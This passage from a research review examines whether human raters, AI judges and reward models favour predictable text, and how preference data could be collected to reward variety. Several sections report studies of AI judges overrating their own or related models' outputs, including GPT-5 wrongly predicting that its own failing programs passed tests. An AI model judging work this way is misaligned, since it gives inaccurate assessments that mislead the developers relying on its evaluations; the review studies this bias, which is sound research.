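The measure is also doubtful. It adds up log-probabilities instead of averaging them per token, and it takes them from a model already tuned as an assistant instead of a base model. The published averages are positive, which a sum of log-probabilities cannot be, and they range from about 1,100 for the short synopses to about 20,000 for the *New Yorker* stories, so they seem to reflect length more than predictability. Saakyan and colleagues used a sounder measure, the rarity of each expression's wording, but all of their readers were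 professional writers.

Researchers could test this directly by scoring the excerpts from Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment with a base model and estimating α separately for trained and general readers. The two excerpts in each pair have the same content and a similar target length, so length would distort the estimates less than it may in HelpSteer. If α were clearly higher among general readers, this would suggest that the choice of raters affects how strongly preference data favours typical text. If α were the same in both groups, the preference for AI text would need another explanation, such as ease of reading.

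## Whether AI judges and reward models share the taste for predictable text

Much preference data now comes from language models instead of people. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o made the roughly 270,000 choices in a preference dataset for Tülu 3. Even when people make the choices, the reward model trained on them is a modified language model. A bias toward probable text could therefore enter training even if no human rater has it.

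Zhang and colleagues' formula might fit an AI judge better than it fits people. A judge built from a base model computes something close to that model's log-likelihood whenever it processes a response, while a human rater has only a feeling of familiarity, which may not match the log-likelihood.

Research on AI judges often conflates three preferences. A judge that prefers predictable text favours the likelier response, whoever wrote it, and tuning on its choices would sharpen the base model's distribution as Zhang and colleagues describe. A judge may instead favour text from its own model family, which matters less when both candidate responses come from the model being trained, because they then belong to the same family. Or it may favour AI style, meaning habits that many assistants share, and tuning could then spread a habit that is rare in human writing, such as naming characters "Elias".

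### Perplexity and self-preference

Researchers knew by 2024 that AI judges tend to overrate their own responses. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that this bias is actually a preference for predictable text, since a model usually gives its own responses a high probability. They took human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two chatbots, and had eight models judge the same pairs.

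GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. This gap probably overstates the bias. People chose GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, so some of its few losses may have been careless votes against a better answer, which a fair judge would also have disagreed with.

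To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by how much the two responses differed in perplexity, a measure that is lower for more predictable text. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they added later. For most of the six, whether the judge had written the response made little difference once perplexity was equal.

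But they could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they never tested the explanation on the judge with the strongest self-preference. They also did not adjust for length, although average likelihood tends to rise with length and AI judges often favour long answers. If the more predictable response was usually the better one, a judge that made fewer random errors than individual voters would also have chosen it more often than they did. The result is suggestive, but it comes mostly from weak models that are now several years old.

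Later studies used tasks with definite answers to test whether self-preference is a bias at all. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models predict whether programs had passed particular tests. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass if it had written the program itself as if an unrelated model had. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that larger models tend to show less self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' study, the largest Gemma and Qwen models showed less than the smallest ones, but GPT-5 showed the most of any model tested.

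Part of this might happen because a model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it again when judging the result. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* raises a similar objection and compares a judge's votes on its own responses with its votes on another model's. With that baseline, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

In a test of instruction-following with open models, Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two responses directly than when they checked each response against a list of criteria. Direct comparison is the usual format for preference data. A majority vote among models from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

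*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tries to separate self-preference from general tastes in style by comparing responses of equal quality. But AI judges supply the quality scores, so any taste they all share would count as quality.

### OLMo-2 and Zephyr, stage by stage

*Is the Judge Its Twin?*, published in September 2026, tests whether the training that makes a model write more predictably also makes it favour predictable writing when it acts as a judge. The two researchers studied OLMo-2 at four stages (base model, SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning) and Zephyr at the first three. All seven versions have about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

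Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, including one that asked for a story about the last phone call ever made. Eleven stories were empty, leaving 1,389. The researchers measured each story's surprise, which is its average negative log-probability per token, under the other family's base model. Training made the stories less surprising, and nearly all of the drop occurred during SFT.

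DPO, by contrast, slightly raised surprise under the other family's base model but made the stories more typical of their own family. The measure of this typicality was a story's surprise under its family's fully trained model minus its surprise under that family's base model. For OLMo-2, the difference fell from 0.43 for the base model's stories to −0.12 after SFT and −0.57 after DPO. On the typicality bias view, preference tuning should have made the stories more predictable to a base model. It did not in this test, although the scoring model was the other family's base model rather than the one from which training started.

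The seven versions judged 200 pairs of stories, each version judging only stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers put an unfinished sentence after the two stories and recorded the probabilities that the next token would be A or B. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Before its taste was measured, each judge had to show that it could tell a story from the same words in random order, by choosing the real story at least 80% of the time. When asked for the "better" response, all seven judges passed, with scores from 88% to 100%. When asked for the "more creative" one, both base models passed and all five trained versions failed, mostly because they kept choosing the response in the same position. The judges' answers about which story was better are therefore more reliable. Even on that question, the judges were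 poor at noticing that a story answered the wrong prompt, scoring 50% to 70%.

The table compares the versions as writers and as judges of which story was better. The last column shows the study's length-adjusted estimates, converted to percentage points for a pair of stories with an average gap in predictability.

| Version | Surprise of its stories, compared with the base model's | Lean towards the more predictable story, as a judge |
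|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | 2.3 points |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | 1.9 points |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | 2.6 points |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | 2.8 points |
| Zephyr base | – | −0.8 points |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | −0.8 points |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | −2.5 points |

OLMo-2's lean grew by only half a point over its entire training, and Zephyr's judges moved slightly towards the less predictable story. Of the seven leans, only the OLMo-2 base model's was reliably different from zero.

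The study used only ten prompts and could have missed a small drift, so the researchers calculated how large a missed drift might be. Their 95% upper bound is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. OLMo-2's original lean could have roughly doubled without the study detecting it. The researchers add that the bound may be too low, because their method can understate uncertainty with so few prompts.

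Even a preference this small could matter after tuning. If OLMo-2's final judge picked the more predictable story 52.8% of the time, tuning on its choices with β at 0.1 would roughly triple that story's odds against the other. But most of the preference was already present in the base model. The study is good evidence that post-training adds little preference for predictable text in these two families. It is weaker evidence about whether judges have such a preference to begin with.

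Even the direction of the judges' preference is uncertain, because the two stories in each pair always came from different stages of training. Stories from later stages were more predictable, but they may also have been better or more polished. When the researchers adjusted for stage among the longer stories, the slight preference of two of OLMo-2's trained judges reversed. The researchers tried to build cleaner pairs but failed because so many of the less predictable stories had broken plots.

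Training changed the judges' response to length more clearly. When choosing the better story, Zephyr's judges increasingly favoured longer stories, while OLMo-2's increasingly favoured shorter ones.

### AI style and predictability pull apart

An AI judge can favour AI writing without favouring predictable writing. In August 2026, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compared 100 stories by people with 100 stories by five models. Human raters and an AI judge scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without being told who wrote them. The human raters found little difference between the two sets of stories, but the AI judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities.

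| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The study calls this self-preference, but the judge gave every story from all five AI models a perfect score for originality and creativity, which looks more like a general preference for AI style. Training on such scores would push a model towards writing like an assistant, but it could not make the model repeat one AI story more than another, because all would earn the same reward.

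The judge also gave lower scores to stories with higher perplexity under the judge itself, most clearly for originality and novelty. This is consistent with a preference for predictable text, but it could equally be a by-product of the preference for AI stories, if those stories had lower perplexity.

The results of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) make the by-product explanation more plausible. The study used 60 pairs of stories, each with one story by a model trained to reason at length and one by a model without that training. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and twenty compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Seven students chose between the stories in each pair. An AI judge, which combined two Llama models and a Qwen model, scored each story separately for qualities such as empathy and engagement.

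The judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. The reasoning model's story had the higher perplexity in every pair, as measured with one of the Llama models that did the judging. Average perplexity was 16.3 for GPT-5's stories and 9.5 for GPT-4o's, and 8.9 for DeepSeek-R1's and 5.1 for DeepSeek-V3's. A judge that chose mainly by predictability would have picked the other story nearly every time.

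A preference for its own model family, or for AI text in general, can't explain the judge's choices either, since no Llama or Qwen model wrote any of the stories and both stories in every pair were by AI. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which GPT-5 tends to write. But DeepSeek's two models write sentences of about the same length, and the judge still preferred DeepSeek-R1 in 19 of 20 pairs, so something else must have mattered too.

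The study does not rule out a mild taste for predictable text, because the reasoning models' stories may have had other merits that outweighed it. But it does show that the relation between perplexity and an AI judge's scores can reverse when the stories change, so Wataoka and colleagues' finding may depend on which chatbots were in their data.

### What reward models add

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favor responses from the models they were built on. They had reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen rank responses from eight models to 977 prompts. Because responses from different models differ in quality, a high rank alone would not show self-preference, so the researchers compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. Reward models built on each base ranked responses from that base model, or from its family, slightly higher than the other reward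 models did. The difference was statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers compared only reward models with the same training data.

Malik and colleagues did not measure likelihood, so the preference they found for text from related models may or may not be a preference for predictable text. A reward model could favour responses from related models because it inherited a tendency to assign them high probability, or because both models learned the same standard for a good answer.

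Developers also have a practical reason to build the reward model and the tuned model from the same family. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the Tülu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before RLHF. Good reward models from its own family raised this to about 60. Reward models built on a version of Llama with different post-training raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, although they were better at recognising good responses. If reward models do inherit a preference for text to which their base model assigns high probability, the setup that works best would also sharpen the tuned model's distribution most directly.

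*RewardBench 2* includes 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gaps among correct answers are smaller than the gap between right and wrong. This is a lenient test of whether tuning would preserve variety. Suppose a reward model scored "red" 0.3 points above "violet" and all wrong answers 2 points below "violet". It would do well on the test, but if a language model had given both correct answers equally often, tuning it with β at 0.1 would make it produce "red" about 20 times as often as "violet".

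*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on creative writing, where responses are often equally correct. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of responses in English and Chinese, from poems to advertisements. An automatic filter removed responses with serious errors. Trained raters then scored the rest from 0 to 3, and the researchers kept pairs with a clear difference. In a typical English pair, the preferred response scored 3, for creative work, and the other scored 2, which the guidelines describe as competent but predictable.

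Four standard reward models, which output a single score, chose the winner 52.7% of the time on average, and fourteen AI judges averaged 53.9%. One reward model that writes out its reasoning first reached 81.8% in English, but two others of that kind reached only about 57% and 63%, so reasoning alone does not explain its success.

The average of 52.7% also hides real differences between models. One standard reward model scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is far above chance. Another, built to judge mathematics, has the same English average as an unrelated model nearly four times its size. The two also have the same score in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error in the results.

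A strong preference for predictable text should have produced scores well below 50%, because the raters had marked the losing responses down for being predictable. Near-chance scores are therefore some evidence against such a preference. But Ying and colleagues matched the responses only loosely for length. The English winners averaged 1,450 words and the losers 840, so a preference for long responses would have raised the scores and could have hidden a preference for predictable ones. Measuring each response's likelihood under a base model, and adjusting for length, would help separate the two preferences.

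In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues also compared automatic scores of open-ended responses with ratings from 25 people per item. Reward models and AI judges agreed less with people when the responses were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed.

Some of that drop is unavoidable. When responses are about equally good, small errors can change their order, and when raters disagree, there is less of a shared preference to match. But Zhang and colleagues expect typicality to decide people's choices in these near-ties. If people and AI judges both broke ties in favour of the more typical response, their agreement should have stayed higher. The drop suggests that any such habit is weak in at least one group, or that people and models differ in what they treat as typical.

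## How preferences could be collected to reward variety

Developers who collect preference data choose which responses raters see, what question raters answer, who the raters are, and how to adjust the answers before training. Any of these choices can give unusual responses a better chance of winning. But researchers have mostly tested them as ways to increase variety, and a method can do that without changing raters' preference for typical text.

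### Showing raters responses that differ

Raters can choose only among the responses they see. If a model tells the mugging joke 90% of the time, four independent samples will all be the mugging joke about 66% of the time, and a rater who prefers the cold brew joke then can't choose it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for values instead of jokes. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers prepared three responses by hand, two for opposite ends of a scale of values and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model.

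One study compared people and models on two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Within every country, people's scores varied widely on both scales. When 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell towards the secular and self-expressive ends, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores.

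Part of the spread among people may be noise, because each person's score on a scale came from only about seven choices. Even people who chose at random would have had different scores. The researchers averaged each model's score, by contrast, over all the prompts. The models' narrow range of answers is therefore the firmer finding, and the one that matters for choosing candidates.

Developers usually draw candidate responses independently. In negatively correlated sampling, each response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this with a single prompt that asked a model for four responses "that represent diverse values", without naming the values. The table shows how often a set of four contained at least one response of each kind, averaged across models.

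| Values | Independent samples | Negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

Raising the temperature did not reliably have this effect, because choosing words more randomly does not necessarily change the values a response expresses.

To test whether the candidate responses affect what models learn, the researchers built three sets of preference data from prompts in the PRISM dataset. The first used independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the second used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated samples, made by asking Llama 3.3 70B for four different answers. An AI judge picked the winner in each pair according to a chosen value, such as traditional values. The researchers then tuned two Llama models on each dataset and had the same judge compare them with the untuned versions. Models tuned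 on either of the first two datasets, whose responses were sampled independently, won only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing about the value. Models tuned on the negatively correlated samples won about 70% to 90% of the time.

Using the same judge throughout is reasonable for comparing datasets, since any errors it makes affect all three. But no person checked whether the tuned models expressed the values better. Each model also learned a single value, so the experiment shows that varied candidates let a developer learn a minority's preference, but not that a model tuned on everyone's pooled choices would give varied answers. With a small β, such a model could still give mostly the majority's favourite.

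Raters can choose an unusual response only if they are shown one, but showing them varied candidates does not weaken typicality bias and may make it more visible. At the per-token α of 0.57 that Zhang and colleagues estimated, raters would choose the likelier of two responses 51% of the time when the responses differ by 0.1 in average log-likelihood, and 76% of the time when they differ by 2.

### Asking about originality

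Raters could score quality and originality separately. When a rater only picks the better of two jokes, the record doesn't show how much originality counted in the choice. Suppose a rater gives the mugging joke 8 out of 10 for quality and 2 for originality, and gives the cold brew joke 7 for both. An ordinary comparison would record a win for the mugging joke. The separate scores show that the two are nearly equal in quality but the cold brew joke is much more original. A developer could then give weight to originality for wedding speeches, which would favour the cold brew joke, and ignore it for tax advice.

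The ratings take longer, and someone has to decide how much weight to give originality. Familiar wording could still raise the quality scores. But lay raters may be able to judge originality, since Hekkert and van Wieringen's study of student art suggests they can recognise it.

In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) derived preferences from creativity ratings. Their dataset, MuCE, contains more than 200,000 responses that people wrote for psychologists' creativity tests, such as poems, metaphors and new uses for everyday objects. At least two raters scored each response. The researchers combined these ratings into one creativity score from 10 to 50, paired responses to the same prompt, and counted the higher-scoring one as preferred. After filtering, they had 42,058 pairs in English.

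A small open model tuned on these pairs with ordinary DPO beat GPT-4o and the other commercial assistants in the researchers' comparison. Asking about creativity may therefore help a great deal. But MuCE also differs from most preference data in that people wrote the responses and every task called for imagination, and these differences may explain part of the result.

The researchers then changed how much each pair counts in training. They gave every winning response four automatic scores:

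- diversity, or how much its meaning differs from that of other winners for the same prompt
- novelty, based on how far apart the meanings of its words are
- surprise, or how improbable another language model finds it
- quality, which is the score from an existing reward model

A pair's weight is the sum of the preferred response's scores for whichever qualities the developer wants to encourage. Surprise is close to the opposite of typicality, so weighting by surprise could offset a typicality bias directly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the mugging joke to the cold brew joke, and the jokes score 0.2 and 0.8 for surprise. Out of 100 choices, the mugging joke's 60 wins count for 12 and the cold brew joke's 40 wins count for 32. The model trains as though about 73% of raters had preferred the cold brew joke.

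The weights have this effect whatever the raters' reasons. They correct a bias if the raters chose the mugging joke because they had heard it before, but override the raters' judgment if they chose it because it was funnier.

Ismayilzada and colleagues found that weighting preference pairs for novelty, diversity or surprise raised a model's score on that measure with little loss of quality. The scores rose partly because the researchers graded the models on the same measures they had used to weight the pairs. When people judged which of two sentence completions was more creative, the model weighted for all three measures beat every baseline, and adding the quality score to the weighting made it slightly less successful. The experiment was small, with 15 participants and 320 comparisons across 20 pairings of models, or about 16 for each. The researchers also entered only the responses with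 the highest automatic scores, so the results describe the models at their best.

The tuned models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that did not ask for them. This may be partly because MuCE includes tests of malevolent creativity. The quality score could also reintroduce typicality bias, because it came from a Skywork reward model and Skywork's preference data favours the more likely response.

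### Judging a set of responses

A rater who compares two individual jokes doesn't see the repetition that annoys users. One remedy is to show the rater two sets of five, such as the mugging joke repeated five times and five different coffee jokes, and ask which set they prefer. Almost everyone would choose the five different jokes. This answers the single-exposure argument, because the preference data would then reflect raters' dislike of repetition.

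*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes two ways to collect human judgments of how diverse a set of responses is. Raters either scored one set on a five-point scale, from identical responses to very diverse ones, or said which of two sets was more diverse. The paper used these judgments to evaluate measures of diversity, not to train a model. Training would need a different question, because a set of five random word strings would be very diverse but useless.

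A reward for a whole set also has to be divided among its members. One option is to reward each response by how much the set's score would drop without it. In the earlier example, where a joke loses most of its value when repeated, removing one of five copies of the mugging joke lowers the set's score by only 2 points, while removing one of five different jokes lowers it by 9 or 10. A model trained on these differences would get little reward for repeating the mugging joke.

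The main drawback of comparing sets of responses is the amount of reading. Two sets of five jokes take a minute or so to read, but two sets of five 500-word stories add up to 5,000 words for one judgment. Judging sets discourages repetition, but raters with a typicality bias might still prefer five different stock puns to five different original jokes. The developer would need another way to deal with that preference.

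### Screenwriters, Reddit users and the French public

Trained readers often prefer different writing than the general public does, so changing the raters changes what the data rewards. For *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters choose the better story continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. They describe such judgments as expensive and limited in scale, so they added pairs on which several AI judges all agreed, regardless of which story was shown first. This added data reflects the AI judges' taste and excludes pairs on which they disagreed.

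Readers' votes are much cheaper. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and other users vote for the ones they like. The training set has 43,827 pairs of stories, and the story with more votes counts as preferred. The researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with similar totals. They also required the winner to be the more recent story, so that it could not have won by collecting votes for longer.

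Forum readers may favour unusual writing more than paid raters do. They read for pleasure, and many will have seen several stories for the same prompt, which makes an obvious plot less appealing. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. Many losing stories felt dry, and some were hard to finish because of a confusing plot or strange wording. Readers seem to have preferred moderate novelty to the most typical text, but this is an impression from 50 pairs, and a story with a twist can still be written in very predictable prose.

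The votes have weaknesses too. Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and research suggesting that people vote partly for social reasons. Nobody asked the voters to compare the two stories in a pair, and some may have read only one.

To test whether the votes reflect taste beyond Reddit, Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. They preferred the highest-scoring story by 57% to 41%. That margin is modest for the two extremes of 64 stories, so either the stories were much alike or the crowdworkers' taste differed considerably from Reddit's.

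A reward model that predicts votes well will not necessarily train a good writing model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) built AI judges from LitBench and used them to tune writing models. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the judges that answered at once produced the better writing model at its peak. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and because another model trained on LitBench scored the writing, the result may not hold for human readers. The result is still a reason to assess a method of collecting preferences by what the tuned model writes.

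Open voting sites can collect even more. On compar:IA, a site run by the French government, visitors write their own prompts and choose between answers from two unnamed models. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, all from unpaid volunteers. Visitors need no account, which encourages them to take part, but researchers know very little about them and can't follow one voter across visits to see whether they consistently prefer typical text. The site is also popular in schools, so its voters may not resemble the public.

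### When agreement becomes a filter

With only one rater per item, a response that 55% of people would choose looks the same as one that everybody would choose. Zhang, Milli and colleagues later used negatively correlated sampling to collect Community Alignment, a preference dataset in which at least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts. Developers need records like these if they want a model to match the split among raters, as Xiao and colleagues propose, instead of always following the majority. The dataset's raters also explained 44% of their choices, which could help distinguish those who found the mugging joke funny from those who just recognised it.

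These methods are expensive. Collecting ten ratings of one item costs as much as rating ten items once each, and Community Alignment's 3,603 raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour.

Many projects treat disagreement among raters as an error, which is sensible because careless raters disagree with everyone and add noise. But a careful rater with unusual taste also disagrees with the majority, and a simple agreement check can't distinguish the two.

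In building MuCE, for example, Ismayilzada and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how reliable each rater was, then searched for the group of raters whose scores were most reliable together. For the preference pairs, they kept only responses on which all the remaining raters agreed. They acknowledge that this last step may "mask genuine sources of rater disagreement". An odd poem that half the raters loved and half disliked would have been excluded, although the dataset is meant to train models to be creative.

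Keeping only the comparisons on which all raters agree can greatly increase the share won by the more typical response. Suppose each rater independently has a 70% chance of preferring a stock joke to an unusual one, and the developer keeps a pair only if all three raters agree. All three choose the stock joke 34.3% of the time and the unusual joke 2.7% of the time, so the stock joke wins about 93% of the pairs that remain.

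In the Bradley-Terry model, requiring three raters to agree triples the difference in reward between the two jokes, which has the same effect on the tuned model as cutting β to a third. The requirement also triples the part of the difference that comes from a shared typicality bias. A preference of 53% to 47% becomes 59% to 41% before tuning amplifies it.

Developers can catch careless raters in other ways. They can show a rater the same pair again a week later. Someone with unusual taste will probably make the same choice, while someone who clicks at random will change their answer about half the time. Community Alignment's quality checks included a training phase, attention tests and human review of raters' explanations, all of which a person can pass without sharing the majority's taste.

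### Correcting for likelihood afterwards

A developer who already has preference data could try to remove the effect of typicality from it. LitBench dealt with a similar problem with length. The longer story had won in 65% of the pairs, so Fein and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference in length and deleted some until winners were shorter as often as they were longer. A reward model trained without this step strongly preferred long stories.

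Balancing the data on likelihood would work the same way. If the likelier response had won 580 out of 1,000 pairs, the developer would delete 160 of those wins, leaving 420 on each side. A reward model could then do no better than chance by always choosing the likelier response. A stricter version would show raters only pairs of roughly equal likelihood, but this would rule out many comparisons between a stock joke and an original one.

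Some of the deleted wins would be good judgments, and work on formatting suggests that losing them can make a reward model worse. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model preferred responses with bold text 89% of the time and responses with lists 92.5% of the time. Filtering out the pairs responsible for the bias reduced it somewhat, but the reward model then did substantially worse on RewardBench, a general test.

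*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method that reweights preference pairs instead of deleting them. The method estimates how counting each pair more heavily would change the reward model's errors on a separate test, then calculates weights that should reduce the bias. The paper notes that surface cues "genuinely predict" which response people chose, so a reward model that relies on them is learning something true about the data. To use the method against typicality bias, researchers would need a test in which the less typical response is sometimes known to be better, which requires a measure of quality that typicality has not influenced.

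Another approach leaves the data alone and corrects the reward:

corrected reward = reward − α × log-likelihood

With the right α, in the same units as the log-likelihood, this cancels the familiarity bonus and returns the exponent γ to 1. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work and point to existing methods that adjust for length and style.

The danger is that the estimated α may include real merits of typical text. Suppose two sets of instructions for resetting a router are equally correct, but one is plainly written and the other is clumsy. The plain version's average log-likelihood is 0.6 higher per token, and 57% of raters prefer it, entirely because it is clearer. Subtracting 0.57 × 0.6, or about 0.34, from its advantage has this effect when β is 0.1 and the starting model writes both versions equally often:

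| Reward | Plain version's advantage | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| From raters' choices | 0.28 | Plain version about 17 times as common |
| After subtraction | −0.06 | Clumsy version about 1.8 times as common |

The raters had no bias, and the correction made the model worse. The correction would be nearly right if the same numbers described two equally funny jokes, one of them more familiar. The calculation uses only votes, which Ferrara and colleagues prove are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

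A developer could limit the damage by estimating α separately for each kind of request, using pairs that independent experts consider equally good, and subtracting only part of the estimate.

### Which designs researchers have tested against typicality bias

To test whether a design reduces typicality bias, researchers could collect preferences for the same prompts in two ways and compare α, ideally among responses of equal quality. The studies of these designs measured other outcomes.

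| Design | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|
| Negatively correlated candidates (Community Alignment) | Range of values among candidates, and whether models could learn those values |
| Creativity ratings and weighted pairs (MuCE) | Creativity, novelty, diversity, surprise and quality of outputs |
| Judgments of sets | How diverse the sets seemed to raters |
| Screenwriters' choices (Li and colleagues) | Agreement with screenwriters, and quality of the resulting stories |
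| Readers' votes (LitBench) | Agreement with votes and with crowdworkers |
| Balancing or filtering pairs | Bias towards length or formatting |

The first three rows concern variety or creativity, and the last concerns biases that resemble typicality bias. Weighting pairs by surprise comes closest to addressing typicality bias because it directly favours less likely text. But higher surprise in the outputs doesn't show whether the raters had favoured typical text.

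Community Alignment may already contain the data for a rough test of typicality bias. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three negatively correlated responses and one default answer from Llama. The default answer is probably the most typical of the four, so a typicality bias should lead raters to choose it more than a quarter of the time. They might also choose it because it is longer, or because a model writes better when it produces one answer than when it produces several at once. Researchers could test for these other causes by scoring all four responses with a base model and adjusting for length and quality. On the prompts with ten or more raters, they could also see whether the preference for likelier responses is widespread or comes from a few people.
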